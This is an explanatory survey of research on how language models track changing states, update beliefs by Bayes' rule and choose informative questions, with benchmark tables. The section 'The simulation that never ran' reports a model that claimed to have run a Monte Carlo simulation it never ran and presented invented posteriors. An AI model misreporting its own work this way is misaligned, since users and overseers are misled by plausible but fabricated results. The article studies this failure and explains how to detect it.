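Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, examined a small transformer trained to write out every intermediate state. They found that 90% of the feed-forward neurons in its last layer each corresponded to one particular next state. Each of these neurons became active for the combinations of previous state and new change that lead to its state, so the network had in effect learned the transition table. Variants that added computation without writing out the states, for example by repeating layers or inserting blank "pause" tokens, still failed on longer sequences.

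Writing out the steps introduces its own errors. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), small trained models most often erred by copying the wrong item from earlier in the text or by updating the state incorrectly. With two of the three formats for writing the steps, incorrect updates became the main error as inputs grew longer.

### A thousand room swaps

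In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026), Lee tested much larger models. Lee devised the method being tested and works at the company Attractor Dynamics, which is withholding the trained readers and the training recipes. Outsiders can therefore rescore the recorded runs but can't rebuild the readers.

The first test used streams of permutations of five items. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B gave the right state after two events in 3 of 100 cases. With reasoning, it was right in 96. The complexity argument can't explain the low score without reasoning, since a model of this size has more than enough layers to combine two permutations. The model usually gave the latest event as the new state. A much smaller model from the same family was right in 296 of 299 cases with one event and 2 of 299 with two, so it could read an event but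 did not combine it with another.

With reasoning, the 27B model got every case right at 8, 16 and 32 events, writing about 240 tokens per event. It got all the states right in 6 of 8 cases at 128 events, and in 1 of 4 at 256 events.

The second test used Korean documents of up to 1,000 lines, each line recording a room swap between two people. An answer counted only if all five final rooms were right. Ten models tried this by reasoning, without running code. Lee then gave seven of them the easier task of reading the document in 50-line pieces and listing the pair in each line. An ordinary program, the *register*, applied the swaps in order.

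| Model | Reasoning alone | Reading, with the register |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 | not tested |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 5 | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 of 5 | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

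Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one. Nemotron solved none, but this is little evidence about its tracking because it reached its output limit on every document before giving an answer. The register also cut Sonnet's median time from 136 seconds to 10, partly because Sonnet could read the pieces in parallel, and reduced its cost by 55%.

A model that solves all five documents could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. One of the five also happened to end with everyone back where they started, so a model could get it right without reading it. The difference between solving none and solving all five is still too large to be luck, but five documents are too few to rank the models near the top.

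It also does not show that the task needs a language model. A simple text-matching rule found the pair in every line and, with the same program, solved all the documents in well under a millisecond each. A language model is useful for reading changes that people describe in their own words, but these are much harder to read. On 500 free-form comments from software issue trackers, a model that Lee trained for this task identified the recorded change 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for guessing from frequencies. On questions about long conversations, adding the register lowered GPT-6.1 Terra's accuracy from 94.7% to 86.0%.

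### How one misread event persists

The register always composes correctly, so every wrong state comes from a reading error. If a reader independently misreads each event with probability ε, the chance of reading n events without a mistake is (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an average of one error per 1,000 events, a reader gets through a 1,000-event document without a mistake only 37% of the time. Two small models with 4 billion parameters each solved only three of the five documents even with the register, and each wrong answer came from a single misread pair.

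Lee also tested a reader, designed for very long streams, that takes each event from the activations of a 0.8-billion-parameter model. In a rerun on a new machine, it read 299 streams of 43,687 events each, about 13 million events in total, and made one mistake, at event 278 of one stream. The reader got every later event right, but the state was wrong from that event to the end of the stream, at 43,410 positions. Lee could not find the cause of the mistake.

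Skipping doubtful events lowers accuracy, because a skipped swap does the same damage as a misread one. In an early trial, skipping them cut the share of correct final states from 80.2% to 1.5% or less. The register can instead apply both plausible readings and keep a set of possible states, which is a simple belief state without probabilities. In a replay of recorded runs with 24 errors, the true state always stayed in the set. But later swaps can't shrink the set, for the same reason that they can't repair an error. The agent stays uncertain until it observes where someone is, and in long streams the register could not give a single certain state at 74% to 99.7% of positions.

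### Which changes are hard to follow

Agents mostly have to follow changes other than swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four levels, which correspond to ways of changing a variable in a program.

| Level | What a change does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | sets a value once and for all | let x = 4 |
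| aperiodic | replaces the old value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| soluble | calculates the new value from the old one | x = x + 5 |
| general finite | moves values between variables | x, y = y, x |

At the second level, the agent needs only the latest assignment to x, because a new assignment replaces any earlier mistake. With additions, the agent needs every change, but the order doesn't matter. With swaps, it needs every change in the right order. Real programs contain the harder kinds of change as well. The researchers counted the steps at which altering a variable could change a program's final output, and many samples from a standard set of Python functions had very high counts.

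If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, an idealised transformer can handle only the first three levels at every length. In practice, transformers trained on up to 256 assignments learned the first two levels but failed on longer sequences, some as soon as the sequences exceeded the training length and others at about ten times that length. They never fully learned swaps, even at the lengths used in training.

The researchers also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the first two levels, but on additions and swaps they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Some failures of this sort come from limits on output. Lee reran part of the benchmark, StateBench, with a cap of 16,384 output tokens. On additions, Opus 5.5 was right in all 17 cases it finished and hit the cap in the other 13. The cap doesn't explain most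 of GPT-6 Sol's failures on swaps, because it finished 26 of 30 cases and got all 26 wrong. With a cap four times as high and more reasoning effort, it solved 1 of 30. When it could write and run a program, it solved 27. The main risk for an agent with a code tool is therefore that it tries to track the changes without using the tool.

### Hybrid architectures

Another approach is to change the network. Recurrent layers update their memory at every token, so they can apply changes in order. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, describe a 7-billion-parameter model in which three of every four layers are recurrent and the fourth uses attention. The recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet, keep a matrix S and update it by

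Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − 2βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

The network computes the vectors k and v and the numbers α and β, which lie between 0 and 1, from each token. The term vkᵀ writes new information, and the part in parentheses rearranges what is already stored. With β close to 1 and k = (1, −1)/√2, that part becomes

I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which exchanges two stored columns, just as two people exchange rooms. The original version of the layer lacks the factor 2. The same k then gives ½[1 1; 1 1], which replaces both columns with their average, so the layer can no longer tell which was which. The hybrid models Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use layers without this factor.

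A recurrent memory has a fixed size, so it is bad at looking up one item in a long list, which attention does easily. Merrill and colleagues trained small models on code that first swaps variables and then uses one of them to pick an entry from a list. The hybrid model, which combines attention and recurrence, stayed almost perfectly accurate as the task grew, while the pure transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse. Without the factor 2, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at 128 swaps.

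The full-size pretrained Olmo Hybrid had the right layers, but on StateBench it was still at chance on swaps at every length, like the ordinary transformer it replaces. The small models had learned from programs that reveal some of their variables' values along the way, a method Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*. Ordinary text rarely includes such intermediate values. Siems and colleagues also found that when some of the changes are not fully visible, recurrent layers with this kind of linear update can do worse than older, nonlinear ones.

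### Who knows what

An assistant may also have to track what other people know. If Ben leaves a meeting and the others agree on a new date before he comes back, the assistant has to remember that Ben still has the old one. Combining these changes is easy, because an arrival or departure replaces the previous entry for that person, and anyone who hears the date once knows it. The difficult part is noticing what each remark and exit means for each person.

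*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how some models answer questions about what characters in a story believe. Attention uses information about where characters and objects appear to retrieve related information from earlier in the text. As with the boxes, the models look up much of the answer when a question requires it.

FANToM, a 2023 benchmark, tests this with conversations that people join and leave. For each piece of information that someone missed, the questions cover what that person believes, who could answer a question about it, and who has access to it. The strictest score counts a scenario only if the model gets every question about it right. That year, GPT-4 scored 12.3 on this measure and graduate students scored 87.5. In a 2026 retest on 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets of questions, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek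 V4 Pro all scored above 60. The 2023 and 2026 scores are only roughly comparable because the retest used fewer questions and a language model as the grader. Stronger models have come out since the retest.

The models did better when they could choose between two descriptions of a person's belief than when they had to list everyone who knew something. People scored about the same on every type of question, as one would expect if they relied on a single picture of the conversation. The models sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated what people knew. Opus 4.8 said a man knew a story that another speaker had told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 left out people who had plainly heard something because they had not explicitly said they heard it.

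Some of the benchmark's answers are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in later, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the official answer, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. One model answered that he believes she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and that answer was marked wrong.

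## Inferring a hidden cause from uncertain evidence

In the room swaps, every report was accurate and the state kept changing, so the agent needed only the prediction step. In diagnosis, the hidden cause stays fixed but the evidence is ambiguous, so the agent needs only the correction step. For example, a patient has the same illness throughout a consultation, and the checkout page failed for one reason.

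### What a good update requires

When the cause stays fixed, Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds, which compare two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of the first hypothesis divided by that of the second, before the agent sees the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, as with the "OK" in the lights example. To compute both, an agent needs a prior and a likelihood for every hypothesis it is considering.

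Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give an example with invented proteins. A laboratory measures the "helix-torsion index" of an unknown protein as −1.47. For the protein Xylocorein, the index follows a bell curve with mean −0.78 and variance 0.43, whose height at −1.47 is 0.354. For Nebulase, the mean is 0.94 and the variance 0.81, and the height at −1.47 is only 0.0122. (Two other candidates fit too badly to matter.) If the two proteins were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now

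1 × 0.354 / 0.0122 ≈ 29

in favour of Xylocorein, a probability of about 97%. If Nebulase had been ten times as common to begin with, the same measurement would leave odds of only 2.9 to 1, or 74%.

A second measurement multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first for any given protein. Ten log lines that record the same failed connection are not ten independent measurements.

Economists have a compact way to describe departures from the rule. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use it to simulate biased decision-makers. In odds form it is

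posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

A Bayesian agent has α = β = 1. When α is below 1, the agent underweights the prior probability of each hypothesis, which is called *base-rate neglect*. It reacts too weakly to evidence when β is below 1 and too strongly when β is above 1.

Filbry and colleagues put the protein question to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, with reasoning switched off. It gave Xylocorein a probability of 64% and Nebulase 36%, which is odds of 1.8 to 1 when the correct odds were 29 to 1. The prior odds were equal, so α has no effect, and β is about 0.17. The model ranked the proteins correctly but adjusted far too little to the evidence.

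### Two standards for an update

Researchers can compare a model's posterior with the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison and is the source of Sobotka and colleagues' measure of agreement with Bayes' rule. In one example, separate prompts are used to measure how likely the model thinks a speaker is to name Jane Austen as a favourite author, how likely an Austen reader is to profess a liking for "social observers", and how likely Austen is after the speaker has said this. Under Bayes' rule, the third probability should follow from the others.

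Over 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between actual and required updates ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). Every model updated too little, and the slope stayed below 0.5 even in the largest models. All were pretrained models with no further training as assistants, so the trend may not extend to current agents.

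A model can be coherent in this sense and still be wrong. If it incorrectly assumes that a crashed database never causes timeouts, it could update its beliefs consistently with that assumption and misdiagnose the shop.

The other standard is a posterior that researchers compute from the true probabilities. Comparing a model's answer with this posterior can reveal wrong likelihoods, but the comparison is fair only if the model has enough information to work out the same probabilities. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that would have led to a worse decision,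 as long as they could reason first. Errors appeared as the number of features grew.

But the reference answer assumed that only the *number* of features present mattered, and the prompt didn't mention this. When Sun and colleagues based the reference answer on past cases with exactly the same features, the errors shrank. At least some of the apparent updating errors probably came from a different but reasonable assumption about how the data arose.

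### Betting tests

Neither comparison means much if a model's probabilities are inconsistent. Filbry and colleagues therefore began with *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that look fair individually by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, a 55% chance to someone else winning. Betting at those probabilities, it would pay $1.05 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

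Three models each answered questions about 30 scenarios. Some scenarios paired an event with its opposite, some used rising thresholds, and some phrased one event in two ways. When each question had its own chat, the models were inconsistent more than half the time in almost every category. When the related questions came in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

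The high rates for separate chats somewhat overstate the inconsistency. Any difference counted, however small, and sampled answers vary even when the question stays the same. Some of the supposedly equivalent questions also differ slightly, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. In a single chat, the model's earlier answer of 50% is in its context, so it can subtract that from 100%. The results still matter for agents built from many separate model calls, because the calls may use incompatible probabilities unless each one includes the earlier estimates.

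### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

The main experiments used two games in which evidence arrives one piece at a time. In 20 Questions, the model had to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. It rated how well each candidate fitted all the answers so far. To test coherence, the researchers compared these ratings with those implied by the model's separate judgments about each animal and question. They repeated the test with 40 animals.

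ProteinWorld tests a model against an external posterior. Each of its five worlds has eight invented proteins with eight attributes, and six experiments that measure those attributes. The prompt states the prior and every distribution, so the model doesn't need knowledge of biology and wouldn't benefit from it. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and the update is the calculation shown above with eight proteins instead of two.

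Filbry and colleagues also ran a program that updated its beliefs exactly and used them to choose experiments. Each choice depends on the current beliefs, so a bad update can also make later evidence less useful.

Without reasoning, the estimates of all five tested models moved far from the correct posterior within a few observations. By the end of both games, every model gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the exact program did. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often ranked the right protein first but gave it too much or too little probability, while the older ones did no better than chance.

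Three of the five models have a reasoning mode, and switching it on greatly improved their results. In the simple ProteinWorld, their posteriors were almost exact regardless of the number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as accurately as the exact program. On the Xylocorein question, it now gave 97% and 3%. In 20 Questions, it stayed mostly consistent with its own judgments for up to ten questions.

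The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic slips or answers that stopped early because the model ran out of tokens. After reaching the correct posterior, the models also wasted thousands more tokens checking it, which would take a lot of compute in an agent that has to update at every step.

### The simulation that never ran

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on each other through nonlinear functions such as squares, and each experiment depends on several attributes at once, so no formula gives the likelihoods. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws many random examples of each protein and averages the probability of the observed results across them.

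Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning but no code tool, set up the problem correctly, recognised that the problem had no exact solution and chose Monte Carlo simulation. It then wrote as though it had run the simulation and gave the supposed results. The table shows one case after two experiments.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning, no code | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
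| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

The invented posterior assigned 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When instructed not to simulate, the model stopped inventing output and reasoned roughly from typical attribute values. It then ruled out two proteins whose correct combined probability was 42%. Assigning a hypothesis zero probability is especially harmful because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no later evidence can raise the probability above zero.

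With a Python tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein. The small differences remaining in the table are about what random sampling would produce. Across the whole test, the model's posteriors were far from the reference without code. With code, they were very close to the reference, and the model identified proteins as well as the exact program did.

A model can avoid inventing the output. Gemma 4 31B, for example, noticed that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an old model, and Filbry and colleagues could read only a summary of its reasoning. The failure is worrying mainly because it is hard to spot from the answer, which is four plausible numbers that add up to 100%. The reliable way to catch it is to check whether the agent's log shows that any code ran.

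### Whether agents still need belief-updating software

Some developers handle unreliable updating by doing it outside the model. BED-LLM, a system for playing games like 20 Questions, prompts the model only with narrow questions, such as how likely a given animal is to produce a "yes". Ordinary software combines the model's answers and calculates which game question would be most informative.

Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM and compared it with a single prompt that asks a reasoning model to carry out the whole procedure. With three recent open models, the single prompt did as well as BED-LLM and sometimes better. They conclude that such strict software may no longer be necessary. They still want agents to keep an explicit record of their beliefs, so that the agents stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect the record.

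The comparison supports this for 20 Questions, but that is an easy case. Most answers about an animal are close to certain, so updating mostly means crossing candidates off a list. On the hard proteins, where the weights mattered, the model succeeded only by writing its own belief-updating software, so a developer no longer needed to write it in advance.

### Why other tests look worse

Other recent results are much less encouraging. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracked the beliefs of seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models (3 to 70 billion parameters) as evidence arrived over many turns. In the simplest task, the models saw up to 100 flips of a biased coin. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip, after h heads in t flips, is (1 + h)/(2 + t). The small models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the large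 models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

The wording of the prompt, "Predict the next flip", may explain part of the overshoot. The researchers treated the model's probability of answering "heads" as its belief that the flip would be heads. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads, and a model that answered this way would look overconfident.

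Another task avoids that problem by asking about a hidden type. The models saw 50 of one viewer's film ratings, with the titles removed, and had to infer which of four types the viewer was and predict their rating of another film. On a scale from 0 (identical to the reference) to 100, the error about the viewer's type fell from 61 for the smallest Llama to 45 for the largest, while the error about the new rating rose from 28 to 53. Some error was unavoidable because the prompt gave only each type's average ratings, while the reference used the full distributions. But that doesn't explain why the two errors moved in opposite directions.

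In a medical task, the models had to allow for patients who exaggerate or play down their symptoms. The strongest assigned about 80% probability to the patient's true reporting style by the middle of the conversation. But even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models classified between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as "emergency".

BayesBench also found that the form of a conversation can change a model's beliefs. The models judged disputes posted on Reddit, either by reading the facts in order or by discussing them with a simulated version of the poster. They were less inclined to blame the poster in discussion. The larger models corrected most of this bias as more facts came out, while the smaller ones tended to remain biased.

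Poker produced the worst results. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 beliefs about an opponent's cards from Llama 3.1 70B. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. This is a clear case of base-rate neglect, since most poker hands are bad. The model's updates were three to six times too large and roughly the same size however strong the evidence was, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06.

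Most of these results are compatible with the near-perfect ones. Reasoning is the best-supported explanation for the difference, because Filbry and colleagues switched it on and off in the same models on the same problems. BayesBench reads each belief from the probabilities of the answer options, so the model can't work anything out first, and Llama 3.1 70B has no built-in reasoning mode. The evidence for tools is similar but comes from just one model. Larger models also usually told the hypotheses apart better within each of these studies that compared sizes, but Llama 3.1 70B was still bad at poker, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B was nearly exact on the simple proteins once it could reason.

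The tasks also differ in whether the prompt supplies the likelihoods. The ProteinWorld prompt states all of them. In poker, the model has to estimate how often its opponent would bet with a bad hand, and if its estimate differs from the one behind the reference answer, it would reach a different answer even if it updated perfectly. None of these studies varied only this factor. The closest evidence is from Sobotka and colleagues, who found that models identified opponents less reliably when they had to derive each type's behaviour themselves, although other things changed as well.

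Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that large models can weigh evidence without being given likelihoods. They gave models testimony from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, without indicating how strong each piece was. Larger models generally updated their beliefs in the right direction, and those beliefs correlated moderately with a Bayesian calculation. Smaller models' updates were noisier. But the calculation used Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of how strong each piece of testimony was. People mostly agreed with these ratings, but the true likelihoods are unknown, so the test measures whether models share a common judgment of the evidence.

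### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

Training may help when nobody can write down the likelihoods. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, since published in *Nature Communications*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user wanted.

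An exact Bayesian program, which started with 624 possible sets of preferences, was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above chance. The best untrained model, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%, and people reached 47%. The models are old, and asking them to reason step by step did not help much.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it made the same recommendations as the Bayesian program, including the mistaken ones. Training on the Bayesian program's recommendations worked better.

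| Accuracy after five rounds | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

After one round, the correct answer often depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed, so a model can't learn to infer it from the evidence. The Bayesian guess, however, depends only on what the assistant has seen.

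The benefit carried over to tasks outside the training data. On the hotel task, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66%. In a simulated online shop with real product descriptions, for which nobody had an exact Bayesian solution, it rose from 54% to 73%. With 500 human users, only the trained models improved from round to round, although the untrained ones started well because most people want cheap flights. The trained models also did better with these users than the Bayesian program, which assumed that people's choices would always match their stated preferences, when in fact they sometimes didn't.

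In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared a version of Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses with one trained on correct answers. The Bayesian-trained model made the same choice as the program 84% of the time, and the other did so 69% of the time. Probes could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from both models, but more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. They then shifted the activations towards a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should not. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77% and the other 52%, where chance is 50%. This is good evidence that the Bayesian-trained model uses its decoded belief, but little evidence that the other does.

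They also calculated the best recommendation directly from each decoded belief. This raised agreement with the program by only 2 points for the Bayesian-trained model and by 9 for the other, so most of the Bayesian-trained model's remaining errors seem to come from the belief itself. They then restricted the attention mechanism in two ways, both of which made the model worse. The results suggested that the model gathers evidence from all the rounds at once more than it updates round by round.

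We don't yet know whether this training would help current reasoning models. They hardly need it for problems like the simple ProteinWorld, where they can calculate the answer, but it would be more valuable for cases like the online shop, where there is no calculation to do.

### When nobody has listed the hypotheses

Most of these tests make the inference easier by narrowing the possible causes in advance. The prompt lists the eight proteins or the four types of viewer, and the true one is always among them. The flight assistant has to discover the user's preferences, but it is given the features of a flight that could matter. The hidden cause also stays fixed throughout.

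20 Questions comes closest to an open-ended problem, because the model must come up with the candidate animals itself and can add new ones after each answer. But the task's coherence score covers only the animals on the current list. If the true animal is missing, the model's beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still give that animal no probability.

In the online shop example, the agent could go wrong by overlooking a possible cause. Suppose it considers only a crashed database and a broken link, and gives each a probability of 50%. It then tests the link and finds that it works. Bayes' rule now gives a crash a probability of 100%, so the agent restarts the database. But a new firewall rule could also have blocked the requests. If the agent had given that possibility 10% and the other two 45% each, the probability of a crash after the test would be 82%, assuming the firewall rule doesn't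 affect the link test. Both updates are correct, and they differ only because the second includes the firewall hypothesis.

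## Choosing what to look at next

The agent in the last example is only 82% sure of a crash, so it could read the firewall's rules before restarting the database. Agents can often reduce their uncertainty by asking, searching or running a test. Each check takes time or money, so they have to judge which one is worth making and when to stop.

### Measuring a question in bits

The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, in bits:

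H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain of the state. When N states are equally likely, it is log₂ N, so an object equally likely to be in any of 16 cells gives an entropy of 4 bits. The *expected information gain* of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each answer weighted by its probability under the agent's current belief.

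| Question about a 4-by-4 grid | Cells left after "yes" | Cells left after "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in the top half? | 8 | 8 | 1 bit |
| Is it in the top row? | 4 | 12 | 0.81 bits |
| Is it in this cell? | 1 | 15 | 0.34 bits |

A "yes" to the last question would locate the object and remove all 4 bits of uncertainty, but the chance of a "yes" is only 1 in 16. A "no" removes just 0.09 bits, so the question removes (1/16) × 4 + (15/16) × 0.09 ≈ 0.34 bits on average. Halving the grid each time always finds the object in four questions, while asking about one cell at a time takes about 8.4 on average.

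The same calculation applies to the online shop. At the start, the more careful agent gave 45% each to a crash and a broken link, and 10% to a firewall rule. If both tests are reliable, testing the link has an expected information gain of 0.99 bits and reading the firewall's rules 0.47, so the agent was right to test the link first. Once it finds that the link works, reading the rules has an expected gain of 0.68 bits. The agent that never considered the firewall would see no value in further tests at that point, because expected information gain can guide an agent only among the possibilities it takes seriously.

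The number of bits an observation provides also differs from its value to the agent. In the tiger problem, the first sound provides 0.39 bits and is worth the penalty for listening because it helps the agent avoid the tiger's door. Learning the tiger's exact weight might provide many more bits but have no value, because it wouldn't help the agent choose a door.

An agent can go wrong by asking questions that tell it little, by acting while a useful check is still available, or by never testing a wrong assumption. Choosing better questions fixes only the first problem.

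### Collaborative Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of questions in a two-player version of Battleship. The Captain has 40 shots to sink four hidden ships on an 8-by-8 board. On each turn, the Captain can either shoot or ask the Spotter, who sees the whole board, a yes-or-no question. The Captain can ask up to 15 questions.

To score a question, a language model translates it into a short Python program that takes a board and returns yes or no. The researchers run this program on many sampled boards that fit what the Captain has seen so far, weighted by how likely each one is. The weighted share of boards that return yes is p. Since Spotters make mistakes, they assume that an answer is wrong with probability ε = 0.1, which gives

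EIG = H₂(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H₂(ε)

where H₂(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. With this much noise, an even split is worth 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the Captain's evidence already implies the answer, p is 0 or 1 and the question is worth nothing.

Forty-two people played 126 games, and three models played as Captain on the same boards. The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found. A perfect score is 1.

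| Captain | Bits per question | Questions worth nothing | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.24 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.72 |
| Program that never asks | none | none | 0 | 0.61 |

The two weaker models used nearly all their questions, and Llama asked most of its questions at the start. People and GPT-5 asked about half as many and kept some for later in the game.

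To remedy this, Grand and colleagues had the model write up to ten candidate questions. Software calculated the expected information gain of each, and the Captain asked the one with the highest. This raised the expected gain of Llama's questions by 0.227 bits, to 0.47, and nearly eliminated worthless questions. But Llama's targeting score rose only from 0.37 to 0.39, and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.47. Even with better answers, the models still chose poor shots. A program that asks nothing and always fires at the tile most likely to be a hit scored about as well as the human players (last row of the table), which also shows how much depends on the shots.

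The large gains came when software also chose the shots and decided when to ask. It asks a question if the best shot's expected chance of hitting after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, is higher than the best shot's chance now. With all three parts, Llama's score rose to 0.76. On the same boards, Llama beat people 82% of the time, up from 8%, and GPT-5 67% of the time, up from 0%. Llama cost $1.44 for 54 games, compared with $144 for GPT-5.

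This comparison favours the software, which could generate legal boards because someone had programmed the rules of the game. Nobody has a program that generates possible faults for the online shop. Choosing questions by the same method also did not help GPT-5, whose score went from 0.72 to 0.70 while its cost more than doubled.

Better questions helped more in the game Guess Who?, where players had eight questions to identify one of 100 characters. Question selection alone raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 73% and Llama's from 30% to 45%.

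The latest model in the results is GPT-5, which MIT News still cited as an example of a state-of-the-art model when it covered the project in June 2026. GPT-5 almost never asked a worthless question, so I expect such questions to be rare in the best current models, at least in games with clear rules.

Written reasoning probably accounts for part of the difference between models. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) tested small open models on identifying one of 40 cities, which takes 5.32 bits. When Qwen3-8B saw only the conversation, it gained 0.17 bits per question and found the city in 8% of games without reasoning, compared with 0.41 bits and 94% with reasoning. Even without reasoning, the answers it received added up to 4.95 bits on average, nearly enough to identify the city, so much of the failure, as in Battleship, was in working out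 what the answers implied.

### Reading a digit through a small window

In *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to look rather than ask. The benchmark uses images of handwritten digits, which current models read easily, and covers all but a small window of each image. The window is 64 pixels wide and the image is 224. The agent moves the window by half its width at each step until it can name the digit. It has up to 36 steps, enough to sweep the whole image. A harder version places two digits side by side and allows 78 steps.

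The ten models got between 83% and 99% of single digits right when they could see the whole image. That dropped to between 13% and 75% when they used the window, in an ordinary conversation that kept every earlier image, thought and action in context. On two digits, the window cut the score of the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, from 97% to 47%, and five of the ten models got none right.

Some models stopped too soon. On single digits, GPT-5.6 Sol answered after an average of 5.7 steps and was right 37% of the time, while GLM-4.6V took 2.8 steps and was right 13% of the time. Toh and colleagues also examined 1,600 two-digit runs in which the models kept written notes. In 323 runs the model answered with only one digit, and in 238 of those it had never seen any part of the other. The researchers suspect that digits are so familiar that part of a stroke is enough to suggest an answer, but they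 did not test this.

Taking more steps didn't guarantee success either. Claude Sonnet 5 took the most steps in both versions, but identified 23% of single digits and none of the pairs. Even in two-digit runs where a model had seen more than three quarters of both digits, it was right only 26% of the time.

### Same glimpses, different memory

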